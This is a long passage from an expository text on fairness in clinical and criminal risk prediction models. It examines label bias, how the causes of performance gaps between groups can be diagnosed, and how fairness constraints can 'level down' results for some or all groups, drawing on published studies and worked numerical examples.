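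Errors in the recorded outcomes make it harder to tell a real difference from a fault. If a model is right about 90% of patients in two groups, but 10% of the outcomes recorded for one group are wrong at random, the model will seem to be right about only 82% of that group, an 8-point gap caused entirely by the recording errors. Systematic errors are worse, because the model learns them, and a test on records with the same errors will not reveal them.

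The last four rows of this table follow Petersen and colleagues.

| Cause of the gap | How to check | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Different risk | See whether scores match true risk in each group | Nothing to repair if they do |
| Harder task | See whether errors stay high as the group's records increase | New measurements or a different task |
| Too few records | See whether errors fall as the group's records increase | More records or a simpler model |
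| Poorly fitting model | Try a separate or more flexible model | A better model or additional inputs |
| Label bias | Compare the recorded outcome with a more accurate measure | A different outcome measure |

These checks can rule out a cause without identifying the right one. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) took a model trained at Stanford to predict prolonged opioid use after surgery and applied it to 397,150 patients in the veterans' health system. Its AUROC was 0.68 for patients who had not taken opioids shortly before surgery and 0.63 for those who had. Retraining on veterans' records raised the overall AUROC from 0.70 to 0.82, but a gap between the two groups remained. The mismatch between Stanford's patients and the veterans therefore explained much of the model's error but not the whole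 gap.

Naderalvojoud and colleagues also count it as a disparity that the model became useful for previous opioid users only at thresholds near 50%, compared with about 20% for patients in general. This difference mostly follows from the group's base rate, because about half of previous opioid users have the outcome. When the threshold is below the base rate, flagging everyone does more good than flagging nobody, so a model has less to add.

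### Sorting the gaps in lung cancer screening

Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, tried to separate fair gaps from unfair ones. They used 5,911 CT scans from 3,492 current and former heavy smokers in an American screening trial. Of these scans, 581 were malignant, meaning the participant had lung cancer. The researchers tested three models. Sybil estimates risk from the whole scan. Venkadesh21 uses only small regions around nodules, which are spots on the lung that may be cancerous. PanCan2b is an older formula that combines features of the nodule with facts such as age and sex.

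The researchers first looked for gaps between groups in AUROC, sensitivity and specificity. For most of the gaps they found, they then picked the ten recorded risk factors whose frequency differed most between the two groups and tested them one at a time. For example, 34% of the men had worked without a mask in jobs that were dangerous for the lungs, compared with 13% of the women. Sybil's AUROC was 0.79 for both sexes among people with this history, but 0.89 for women and 0.82 for men among everyone else. Because the gap persisted among people without this history, the researchers concluded that working without a mask did not explain it.

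A factor counted as a possible explanation only if the gap shrank and lost statistical significance in both halves. The researchers then asked whether the factor was medically relevant. They followed JustEFAB, an ethical framework under which a gap is unfair if it would systematically worsen a group's treatment because of who its members are rather than because of clinical need.

| Model and groups | Result | Factors that seemed to explain it | Verdict |
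|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil: men and women | AUROC 0.81 and 0.88 | Height | Unfair |
| Venkadesh21: Black and White participants | Sensitivity 39% and 69% | None | Unfair |
| Sybil: BMI below 25, and 25 or above | Specificity 46% and 53% | Emphysema | Less ethically significant |
| PanCan2b: without and with a high school diploma | Specificity 36% and 45% | Age and nodule size | Fair |
| Sybil: without and with a high school diploma | Specificity 36% and 51% | None | Unfair |

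The sensitivities are for a threshold at which the model has 90% specificity overall, and the specificities are for a threshold at which it has 90% sensitivity overall.

Emphysema, a lung disease, is a known risk factor for lung cancer and was more common among thinner participants (47%, against 32% of the others). Older people and people with larger nodules also have a higher risk. A model that raises more false alarms in these groups may be responding to a real difference in risk, as with the infra-marginality described earlier. Splitting the participants by height made the gap between men and women statistically non-significant. But height has no strong link to lung cancer, so the researchers did not accept it as a clinical reason for Sybil to work less well on men.

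The evidence about height is thin. Only 6% of the women were taller than 68 inches, which suggests about 150 scans, perhaps 15 of them malignant. In a group that small, a gap can easily lose statistical significance even if height doesn't explain it. Testing factors one at a time can also miss real causes. If age and nodule size each caused half of a gap, testing either one alone would leave the other half in place, and the researchers might conclude that neither mattered. "Unexplained" here means that no single recorded factor accounted for the gap.

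Venkadesh21 had an AUROC of 0.89 for both sexes on the same scans, which is stronger evidence that Sybil has a fault. Men's scans must contain enough information for a much better result than Sybil's 0.81. Gaur and colleagues suggest that Sybil's predictions may depend on misleading cues, since other researchers have shown that it can identify a person's sex, height and weight from a scan. But earlier tests of Sybil, on other scans from the same trial and at two American hospitals, found no such gap between men and women, so the fault may matter only in some populations.

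### What 28 malignant scans can show

The gap in Venkadesh21's sensitivity between Black and White participants is the largest in the study and is based on the fewest cases, with only 28 malignant scans from Black participants. The model flagged 11 of these scans (39%, 95% confidence interval 23% to 59%), and would have flagged about 19 with the sensitivity it had for White participants. Some of the scans may also come from the same person, because the trial screened people once a year for three years.

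That interval does not overlap with the one for White participants (65% to 73%), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But Gaur and colleagues made more than a hundred comparisons of sensitivity and specificity, and the intervals for Black and White participants did overlap at the other two thresholds. The difference in AUROC, 0.82 against 0.89, was not statistically significant.

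More Black participants than White participants had high blood pressure (54% against 33%), so the researchers tested whether this could explain the gap. Among people with high blood pressure, sensitivity was 19% for Black participants and 65% for White participants, and they concluded that it could not. The 19% is 3 scans out of 16. The other 12 of the 28 scans came from Black participants without high blood pressure, and the model correctly identified 8 of them (67%), close to the figure for White participants. Nearly the whole gap therefore comes from people with high blood pressure. Something specific to the Black participants in that group may be causing the model's errors, or the result may be due to chance, since there were only 16 scans.

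Gaur and colleagues think the probable cause is too little data from Black participants, who provided only 3% of the scans. The trial admitted only people who had smoked at least 30 pack-years (one pack-year is a pack a day for a year), which excludes many Black Americans who develop lung cancer after smoking less. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by adding data.

They report no comparable racial gap for the other two models. By their figures, Sybil flagged 12 of the 28 scans at the same specificity, and PanCan2b flagged 10. All three models therefore did about equally badly for Black participants. The findings differ mainly because sensitivity for White participants was 69% for Venkadesh21, 59% for Sybil and 38% for PanCan2b. A hospital that replaced Venkadesh21 with PanCan2b would nearly close the gap, but it would miss far more cancers in White participants without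 finding any more in Black participants.

Gaur and colleagues warn that bias mitigation can "flatten relevant differences across the population", lower overall performance, or improve results for one subgroup while worsening them for another. They base this warning on earlier work and did not test any mitigation method themselves. One of their examples is adversarial training, which could stop Sybil from recognising a person's sex but might also remove information that helps to predict cancer. PanCan2b, for instance, gives a woman 82% higher odds of cancer than a man whose other inputs are the same. If that difference is real, removing it would make the scores less accurate for both sexes.

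### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Gaur and colleagues assumed that the trial had recorded cancers correctly. That is often reasonable for cancer, but many models predict only a proxy for the outcome that matters. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as nurses' time and additional appointments. The tool was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

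Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. On average, the Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than the White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less at a given level of illness. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

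To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Someone who judged the swaps by predicted cost would have concluded that they made the programme less accurate, even though they gave places to sicker patients, whom the programme was meant to help.

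Missed diagnoses in one group can create a false trade-off. Suppose 300 people in each of two groups have warning signs of a disease, and half of them in each group have it. Doctors have diagnosed all 150 cases in group A but only 90 of the 150 in group B. A model trained on diagnoses will estimate the risk at 50% in group A and 30% in group B, so a programme that allocates 300 places by predicted risk will give them all to group A. Splitting the places equally seems to reduce the number of cases found from 150 to 120, because only diagnosed cases are counted, but the programme actually finds 150 either way.

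Label bias can also hide a real trade-off. Suppose the risks really are 50% and 30%, but doctors have wrongly diagnosed another 60 people in group B, so the records show 50% in both groups. An equal split then appears to find as many cases as any other, but it actually finds 120, while giving every place to group A would find 150. Neither mistake is visible in the diagnoses. Petersen and colleagues stress that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels, so researchers need a better measure of the outcome, or at least a second measure to compare with the existing one.

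*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) describes one such comparison. With predicted cost as the outcome, Black and White patients in the high-risk group differed significantly on a measure of how easily a model can learn from each group's data, but the difference was no longer significant when the outcome was the number of active chronic conditions. This supports the earlier diagnosis, although the number of chronic conditions recorded also depends on which ones doctors have found.

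Even a correctly recorded outcome can be misleading if treatment has changed it. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, note that a sound model will seem to overestimate risk in a group that receives effective treatment. Suppose the model correctly gives two groups a 20% risk of a heart attack, and doctors give only the first group a drug that halves the risk. Only 10% of that group will then have a heart attack. Lowering the group's scores to match could lead doctors to withdraw the drug. Neher and Wolfson instead compare scores with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment. This works only if the data include enough information about why some patients were treated.

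### Arrests and offences

Criminal risk tools use arrests as a proxy for offences, much as cost was used as a proxy for illness. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite research in Seattle which found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did. They show that in such cases a model can get better at predicting arrests while getting worse at predicting crime.

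Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a fifth in another. Two people, one from each neighbourhood, were each arrested twice last year. The first probably committed about four offences and the second about ten. Suppose also that the number of offences a person commits tends to move halfway towards an average of six a year. The first person will commit about five offences next year, leading to 2.5 arrests on average, and the second will commit about eight, leading to 1.6. A model that uses the neighbourhood will correctly give the first person the higher risk of arrest. A judge who treats that as the risk of crime will detain the person likely to commit fewer offences.

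Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general version of this. Among people who are alike in every other input, an input may be linked to the recorded outcome in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. Under certain conditions, leaving that input out then improves predictions of the true outcome. Researchers can measure the input's link to the recorded outcome, but usually not its link to the true outcome, because nobody has recorded the true outcome.

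One study illustrated the difficulty with 25,918 felony cases from one American county. One model used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed area. Since nobody knows which of these people went on to commit crimes, the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The simpler model predicted crime better if people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest record, and the fuller model did better if they offended sufficiently more. The arrest data cannot show which assumption is right. The same doubt applies to any estimate based on arrests, including those from Broward County.

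In health care the second link is easier to check. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the data from the study of the cost-based tool to train two models to predict future cost. The fuller model had 150 inputs, and the simpler one had 128 because it left out past costs and demographic data, including race. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size they tried, the simpler model selected more of these patients and more Black patients.

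This does not contradict the proof by Manski and colleagues, because both models predicted the wrong outcome. Predicting illness directly would be better still where the data allow it.

### Emergency admissions with and without race

The emergency department study mentioned earlier, published in August 2026, is harder to interpret. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* uses data from 376,211 visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. The researchers trained one model on facts available soon after arrival, such as the patient's main complaint, age and vital signs, and a second on the same facts plus race. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.838 to 0.839, and accuracy stayed at 76.8%, but the results within each group changed much more.

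| | Share admitted | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race | Specificity without race | Specificity with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 43.5% | 0.647 | 0.654 | 0.829 | 0.821 |
| Black patients | 28.4% | 0.535 | 0.432 | 0.886 | 0.929 |
| Hispanic patients | 25.1% | 0.489 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.943 |

The fall in sensitivity for Black and Hispanic patients is large, but it has at least two possible explanations, with opposite implications for patients.

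One explanation is that including race corrected an overestimate. Black patients had a lower admission rate than White patients, so leaving out race could have made their scores too high. Adding race lowered Black patients' predicted probabilities by 3.1 percentage points on average. In the test data, this meant 1,509 fewer flags for Black patients, and doctors had admitted 735 of these patients, or 49%. If the model used the usual cut-off of 50%, a share of about half is what one would expect when patients with an even chance of admission move from just above the cut-off to just below it. The model missed 735 more admissions but made 774 fewer false flags. The AUROC could stay almost the same because most patients' rankings barely changed.

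The other explanation is label bias. Doctors may have sent home too many Black patients who needed a bed, and the model with race may have learned to do the same. Both models were generally well calibrated in every group, which fits either explanation because calibration compares the predictions with the doctors' decisions.

The researchers ruled out some technical causes. They trained each model 50 times from matched starting settings, so the changes are unlikely to be random variation in training. Duplicating records until every group was the same size reduced the average change for Black patients, but it was still −1.5 points. When the researchers then shuffled the race labels among patients, the average change for Black patients was only 0.3 points, so the shift came from the information about race.

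Patients' outcomes after discharge would be better evidence. If, among discharged patients with the same score, Black patients later died or returned seriously ill more often than White patients, that would suggest that doctors had admitted too few Black patients. If the rates were equal, the lower predictions would look more like a correction. The study doesn't make this comparison. It also could not distinguish doctors' decisions from patients' decisions, and some patients refuse admission.

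The model's purpose also matters. A hospital that wants to know how many beds it will need tonight should predict actual admissions, including any that result from biased decisions. If it wants help deciding who needs a bed, it should not treat past decisions as correct. The drop in sensitivity from 0.535 to 0.432 is a reason to investigate before using the model to help decide who needs a bed, but it does not establish that the model with race is worse at recognising sick patients.

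### Race as a correction for unequal records

Adding race can also compensate for errors in a model's inputs. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) predicted who would develop bowel cancer within ten years among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. A family history of the disease is a standard warning sign, but this information seemed less reliable for Black participants. They reported a family history less often than White participants (5.9% against 8.4%), although they developed the cancer at a slightly higher rate. They were also more likely to say that they did not know their family history.

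A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no measurable difference among Black participants. A model without race had to give family history the same weight for everyone, so it lowered Black participants' estimated risk too much when their records showed no family history. It underestimated their risk and overestimated that of White participants. Zink and colleagues then added race and let the weight of family history differ between the two groups, which improved calibration for both. As in other cases, a small increase in overall AUROC, from 0.606 to 0.613, accompanied a large change in who might get care. The share of Black participants who fell in the riskier half of the sample, and so would be more likely to get screening, rose from 66.1% to 74.4%.

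Missing reports probably do not explain the whole difference. Suppose 10 of every 100 Black participants have a family history, which raises their risk from 1% to 1.74%, but only 6 report it. The other 94 include 4 people with an unreported history, so their average risk is 1.03%. The 6 who report a history would still have a risk about 69% higher than the other 94, but the confidence interval for Black participants extended only to a 29% increase in the odds. Some participants may have reported the wrong cancer, or those who knew their family history may have had more screening afterwards. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of misreporting could contribute, and they found similar results when they coded family history in different ways.

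The adjustment can improve the scores whatever the exact cause, as long as the cancer records are sound. Zink and colleagues got similar results with several definitions of the outcome, but they caution that adjusting for race may not help if a model is trained on a biased label. The adjustment also depends on how clinics record family history. If they started to record it equally well for everyone, a model that still gave it almost no weight for Black patients would underestimate the risk for those with a family history.

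## How closing a gap can leave one group or every group worse off

Even when a gap between groups comes from a faulty model, closing it may not help the people the model serves badly. Requiring equal error rates makes the rates match but doesn't determine how high they are. Two groups have equal sensitivity whether doctors find 90% of the sick people in each or only 40%. Most software sets the level by maximising overall accuracy. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why maximising accuracy while requiring equal error rates tends to make the better-served group worse off.

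### The cheapest route to equality

Their example is an imaginary AI system that predicts who will develop lung cancer. Its sensitivity is lower for Black patients than for White patients, perhaps because it learned mostly from White patients' records. Mittelstadt and colleagues give no figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the system assesses 1,000 Black and 1,000 White patients, and 100 people in each group will develop cancer. It flags everyone with a risk above 50%, the threshold that maximises accuracy, and identifies 60 of the Black patients who will develop cancer and 80 of the White patients who will. There is no limit on the number of scans.

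Changing a decision lowers accuracy least when the patient is close to the threshold, because predictions are least certain there. Twenty-five Black patients have a risk of 40%, just below the threshold. Flagging them finds 10 more cancers but adds 15 false alarms, so wrong decisions rise by 5. Most people would accept that, since a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. Flagging them also raises sensitivity for Black patients to 70%, which is still 10 points too low for equality.

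The unflagged Black patients at highest risk have only a 10% chance of developing cancer. Finding 10 more cancers among them means flagging 100 people, which adds 90 false alarms and avoids 10 missed cancers, a net increase of 80 wrong decisions. But 16 White patients are just above the threshold, and 10 of them will develop cancer. Removing their flags misses those 10 cancers and avoids 6 false alarms, a net increase of only 4 wrong decisions.

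| | At the start | 25 more Black patients flagged | The same, with 16 White patients unflagged | The same, with 100 more Black patients flagged instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found in Black patients | 60 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Cancers found in White patients | 80 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Gap in sensitivity | 20 points | 10 points | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions added | 0 | 5 | 9 | 85 |

Software that selects the most accurate way to equalise sensitivity will remove the White patients' flags. Black patients gain nothing further from this. Ten White patients miss an early diagnosis, and the system finds 140 cancers in total, the same number as before any attempt to make it fairer.

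The problem arises partly because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. If finding a cancer is worth 20 false alarms, flagging the 100 extra Black patients is as good as avoiding 110 false alarms (10 × 20 − 90), while unflagging the White patients is as bad as adding 194 (10 × 20 − 6). An objective that weighted the errors this way would therefore reverse the choice in this example. It would not always prevent levelling down, because the theorem by Corbett-Davies and colleagues holds for any relative weight of the two errors. Wherever the best threshold lies, the patients closest to it in both groups can be reclassified with the least loss.

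In the screening programme with 700 places, every place that group B gained had to come from group A. Mittelstadt and colleagues are concerned with a different kind of loss, one that isn't needed for anyone else to gain. Whether equality could ever justify such a loss is a moral question, but people leave the choice to the software without asking that question.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also looked for the pattern in two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They ran Fairlearn's introductory example, which uses census data, with a more flexible model than the original, and required equal shares flagged, equal sensitivity and equal specificity in turn. Each time, the figure rose for the worse-off group and fell for the better-off group. Reweighing in IBM's toolkit produced the same pattern. They concede that they cannot tell from these results whether the losses were necessary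 for the gains, so the results are better evidence of how common the pattern is in standard tools than of how much of it is avoidable.

The mechanism also requires a model that can tell the groups apart. Otherwise, the model can't treat borderline patients in the two groups differently, and the worse-served group may gain nothing.

### Models that get worse for everyone

A model can also become more equal by getting worse for every group. Suppose a hospital replaced half of the imaginary cancer system's decisions with coin tosses. Sensitivity would fall from 80% to 65% for White patients and from 60% to 55% for Black patients. The gap would halve, but the system would miss more cancers in both groups. Replacing every decision with a coin toss would satisfy equalised odds, with a sensitivity of 50% for both groups.

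Some training methods meant to narrow a gap between groups unintentionally make both groups worse off. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested methods including oversampling, adversarial training and penalties on the gap between men and women. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as whether the person is wearing glasses. Averaged over 13 labels, every existing method lowered accuracy for both sexes, and the gap narrowed because the better-served sex lost more. All but one of the methods also lowered sensitivity, although equal sensitivity was one of the standard goals.

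Their explanation is that modern image networks are large enough to fit their training images almost perfectly. The networks make hardly any errors on those images in either group, so a penalty on the gap between groups has almost nothing to correct. The gap appears on new images and comes almost entirely from variance, one of the three parts of error described earlier. A developer can measure it only on held-out data, meaning images set aside from training, but none of the existing methods examined in the study used held-out data to enforce fairness. Zietlow and colleagues observed the losses, but only conjecture that the penalties cause them by acting like noise, which weakens the network in general.

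Simpler models, by contrast, make many errors even on their training data, so a penalty can move errors from one group to another, which may leave one group better off.

### Hospital records

The theory applies to networks that have nearly memorised their training data, but developers of clinical models usually stop training earlier. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, stopped early and still found that most groups were left worse off.

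Pfohl and colleagues used records from 198,644 patients at Stanford's hospitals, 8.1 million people in an insurance database and 26,170 intensive care patients in Boston. Their neural networks predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days. They trained models with six kinds of penalty for each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic (age, sex, or race and ethnicity), and varied λ, the weight on the penalty, from 0.001 to 10.

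With few exceptions, a larger penalty on differences in error rates meant worse performance for every group. Calibration within the groups generally got worse too. Sometimes the penalty failed to reduce the difference it targeted. When Pfohl and colleagues penalised differences between the scores of men and women who were later readmitted, their measure of the difference rose from 0.0056 to 0.0069 at the largest penalty.

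Penalties that aimed at demographic parity had more varied effects. The most encouraging result was for readmission at Stanford, where a fairly large penalty raised the AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. The ordinary model's AUROC for the other groups was between 0.71 and 0.80. However, only 5.8% of the 7,813 Black patients at Stanford were readmitted, and the test used a tenth of the data, so the improvement is based on about 45 readmitted Black patients. Pfohl and colleagues also picked it out of a very large number of comparisons, so it could easily be chance.

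The steady decline under the error-rate penalties is much harder to dismiss, because it recurred across databases and outcomes. It may still overstate the harm from closing gaps in general, because Pfohl and colleagues tested only penalties. They note that methods that set an explicit limit on the gap might do less damage.

### Chest X-rays and other medical images

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, compared nine methods on two large collections of chest X-rays, one from Boston and one from Stanford. The models had to recognise a collapsed lung, a fracture or an X-ray with no sign of disease. The researchers looked closely at three penalties for unequal error rates. When the penalty's weight, λ, was large enough, all three equalised the rates between ethnic groups, but AUROC dropped sharply and calibration worsened. No group improved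 on any measure, except where higher sensitivity came with lower specificity.

Other methods in the comparison were designed to improve results for the worst-served group directly. None beat simple balancing, which trains the model on images from each group equally often.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. A radiologist reread 1,200 reports that the software had marked as showing no disease and agreed with only 64% of the labels. The labels were about equally poor across sexes and ethnic groups but worst for patients over 80, for whom the models also seemed to perform worst. Some of the age gap may therefore be label bias. A method that closes a gap caused by label bias partly trains the model to reproduce the software's mistakes.

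In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) tested whether any mitigation method works reliably across medical imaging. They trained more than 7,000 models on ten datasets, which included X-rays, skin photographs, eye scans, CT scans and brain scans, and compared ordinary training with ten alternatives. None of the alternatives was significantly better on overall AUROC, the AUROC of the worst-served group or the gap between groups. The same was true when they tested the models on chest X-rays from a different hospital or brain scans from a different type of scanner.

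Some of the ten methods may still be useful. The statistical test checked whether any method ranked consistently higher across the datasets, so it would miss one that helped a great deal with one kind of problem and not at all with others. Half of the datasets also had fewer than 600 images. Zong and colleagues think the methods may fall short because each targets a single cause of bias, while real datasets often have several.

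An easy change to how developers select a model did help. Developers usually train many versions and keep the one with the best overall result. When Zong and colleagues instead chose among ordinary models by the result for the worst-served group, that group did significantly better, and overall AUROC did not fall significantly.

### Corrected models at new hospitals

Two years later, a study with some of the same researchers as the nine-method comparison had a more hopeful result, at least within one hospital's data. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using six training methods. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had false negative rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several methods closed this gap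 with a similar AUROC.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues looked at a gap in one error rate at a time. A method can close such a gap by raising or lowering all the scores in one group, which has the same effect as giving that group a different threshold. This leaves the AUROC within each group unchanged, as the change of lung equation did. A hospital therefore can't tell from a stable AUROC whether the gap closed because the model missed fewer patients in one age group or more in the other.

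Among models used to identify X-rays with no sign of disease, those with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85. A doctor using a model with more equal error rates would therefore have more reason to interpret the same score differently for young and old patients.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. For 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, they checked whether the models with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere. For gaps between age groups in diagnosing fluid around the lungs, the match was almost perfect (a correlation of 0.98). In five combinations, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another three, the correlation was positive but weak.

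One case went in the opposite direction, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, a model wrongly classed ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points among women and 0.8 points among men. The move harmed both sexes, and a gap appeared because it harmed women more. A hospital that relied on the developer's fairness test would not have known about the extra errors or the gap.

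Networks trained to detect disease also pick up information about age, sex and race. Choosing the models that had picked up the least of this information gave smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than choosing those with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six training methods, a form of adversarial training gave the smallest gaps at new sites. But these are again results about gaps, and Yang and colleagues warn that enforcing equality can lower performance for all groups. They also caution against removing demographic information where it has a causal role, as sex does in breast cancer.

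### Results from 2025 and 2026

Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, report a case in which a gap narrowed mostly because results improved for worse-served groups. They kept a network already trained on chest X-rays and replaced only its last layer with a set of decision trees, so they retrained about 20,000 parameters instead of 8 million. Bias fell most when they also used active learning, which repeatedly adds the images with the least certain predictions to the training data.

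As an illustration, they give false negative rates for fluid around the lungs in women of three racial groups.

| | White women | Black women | Asian women | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mitigation | 15.9% | 15.4% | 13.6% | 2.3 points |
| After mitigation | 14.9% | 14.3% | 13.9% | 1.0 point |

For every 1,000 women with the condition in each group, the model would miss 10 fewer White women, 11 fewer Black women and 3 more Asian women. The gap narrowed by 1.3 points, with 1.0 coming from better results for White women, who had the highest rate of missed cases at the start, and 0.3 from worse results for Asian women. This is a much better result than the general decline in the earlier studies.

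This evidence is limited. Mottez and colleagues give no margins of error for these rates, so a change of 0.3 points may be noise. They also say they chose thresholds to give a sensitivity above 95%, which is inconsistent with false negative rates of 14% to 16%. The table covers only one condition, and only in women.

They chose the model's settings on validation data, the kind of check that Zietlow and colleagues had found missing from earlier methods. But the score they used was overall performance minus the gaps for sex, age and race, and levelling down can raise that score. Suppose the best-served racial group makes up a tenth of patients and its result falls by 5 points. Overall performance falls by about half a point and the gap by up to 5, so the score can improve by about 4.5 points even though nobody has gained. The method seems to have largely avoided this in the example above, but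 the score did not rule it out.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares methods on seven datasets and reports that carefully tuned ordinary training matched or surpassed many methods designed for fairness. No method was best on every dataset, and the trade-off between fairness and performance was most pronounced for methods that use penalties. The benchmark also includes a technique that randomly alters training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. Although it was not designed to reduce bias, it improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets. This fits the theory that gaps in image models come mainly from poor performance on new images, since training on more varied images improves that performance.

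*Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) also reports milder results than the earlier ones. The study covers models that diagnose disease from images reconstructed by other software. Mitigation left diagnostic performance mostly stable, though it deteriorated more on a set of brain scans than on chest X-rays. However, bias on the chest X-rays fell only slightly.

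*OxEnsemble* (2025) warns that levelling down can be fatal for patients and argues for a minimum standard for every group instead of equal results. Its method, which combines several models, outperformed the alternatives on two collections of skin images. Trying to make a model fairer therefore does not inevitably cause the general deterioration that Zietlow and colleagues found, although penalising gaps remains a risky way to do it.

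### What a gap alone conceals

Papers on fairness methods often report overall accuracy and the size of the gap, but not the results for each group. In the imaginary cancer system, the 20-point gap could be halved in at least three ways.

| | Sensitivity for Black patients | Sensitivity for White patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Flag more Black patients | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
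| Flag fewer White patients | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Replace half the decisions with coin tosses | 55% | 65% | 10 points |

If a report gave only the gap, all three changes would look equally successful. Adding overall accuracy would show the problem with the coin tosses, because accuracy would fall sharply, but it would not usefully distinguish the other two changes. Flagging the 25 Black patients at 40% risk adds 5 wrong decisions and unflagging the 16 White patients adds 4, so the change that misses 10 more cancers would look slightly better than the one that finds 10 more. Readers who see a small loss of accuracy and a narrower gap tend to assume that one group was made worse off to help another, when the change may not have helped anyone.

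A gap can also widen when results improve for the worse-served group. Zietlow and colleagues developed a method that generates synthetic faces to make the training data more varied. In one test with 10,000 training images, it raised overall accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6% and accuracy for the worse-served sex from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in sensitivity widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. Anyone choosing the model with the smaller gap would have rejected one that was slightly more accurate for the worse-served sex. In a benchmark by Zong and colleagues, the highest-ranked method consistently improved results for all groups but sometimes widened the gap between them.

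Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its error rate in the worst-served group. This would catch the coin tosses and the synthetic faces, but not the change that only removes White patients' flags, because sensitivity for Black patients stays at 60%. A single error rate is also easy to manipulate, since flagging everybody raises sensitivity to 100% in every group. A hospital therefore needs both error rates for each group, before and after the change, and the number of patients each rate is based on. Even Mottez and colleagues, who published false negative rates for each race, gave only the gap for false positives, so readers cannot tell whether White and Black women got fewer missed diagnoses because the model improved or because it flagged more healthy women.

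Relying on a measure of the gap can do more damage once that measure becomes a legal requirement. Under a settlement over discrimination in advertising, Meta introduced a system to reduce differences between the groups of people who see certain ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that, in tests with real ads, the system reduced the differences that the settlement measures but made the ads more expensive to deliver, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. Meta could still comply because the settlement's measures do not require the total number of views of these ads to stay the same.

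## How gains move from one subgroup to another

When a method narrows a gap between groups, one group often does better while another does worse. This is a transfer if the second group's loss makes the first group's gain possible. If the loss could be reversed without reducing that gain, it is levelling down, even though the first group gained at the same time.

### Where transfers come from

The simplest reason gains move between groups is a fixed number of places, as in the earlier screening programme. A shared model can also move gains when places are unlimited. Suppose a simple model can learn only one cut-off on a blood test and flags everyone above it. The disease becomes common above 50 in group A and above 40 in group B. Group A has 100 people between 40 and 50, of whom 20 have the disease. Group B has 50 people in that range, of whom 35 have it. The table shows the number of wrong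 decisions about these 150 people.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 50 for everyone | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Cut-off of 40 for everyone | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| 50 for group A, 40 for group B | 20 | 15 | 35 |

Ordinary training sets the cut-off at 50, which gives the fewest errors of any single cut-off. If the developer gives errors in group B more than three times the weight of errors in group A, the cut-off moves to 40. Group B then has 20 fewer errors and group A has 60 more, and a model with only one cut-off can't reverse one change without reversing the other. A more flexible model with data on each person's group, or a measurement that explains the difference, could learn both cut-offs and avoid this transfer, though it could not add places to a full programme.

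### Eight methods on 44 tasks

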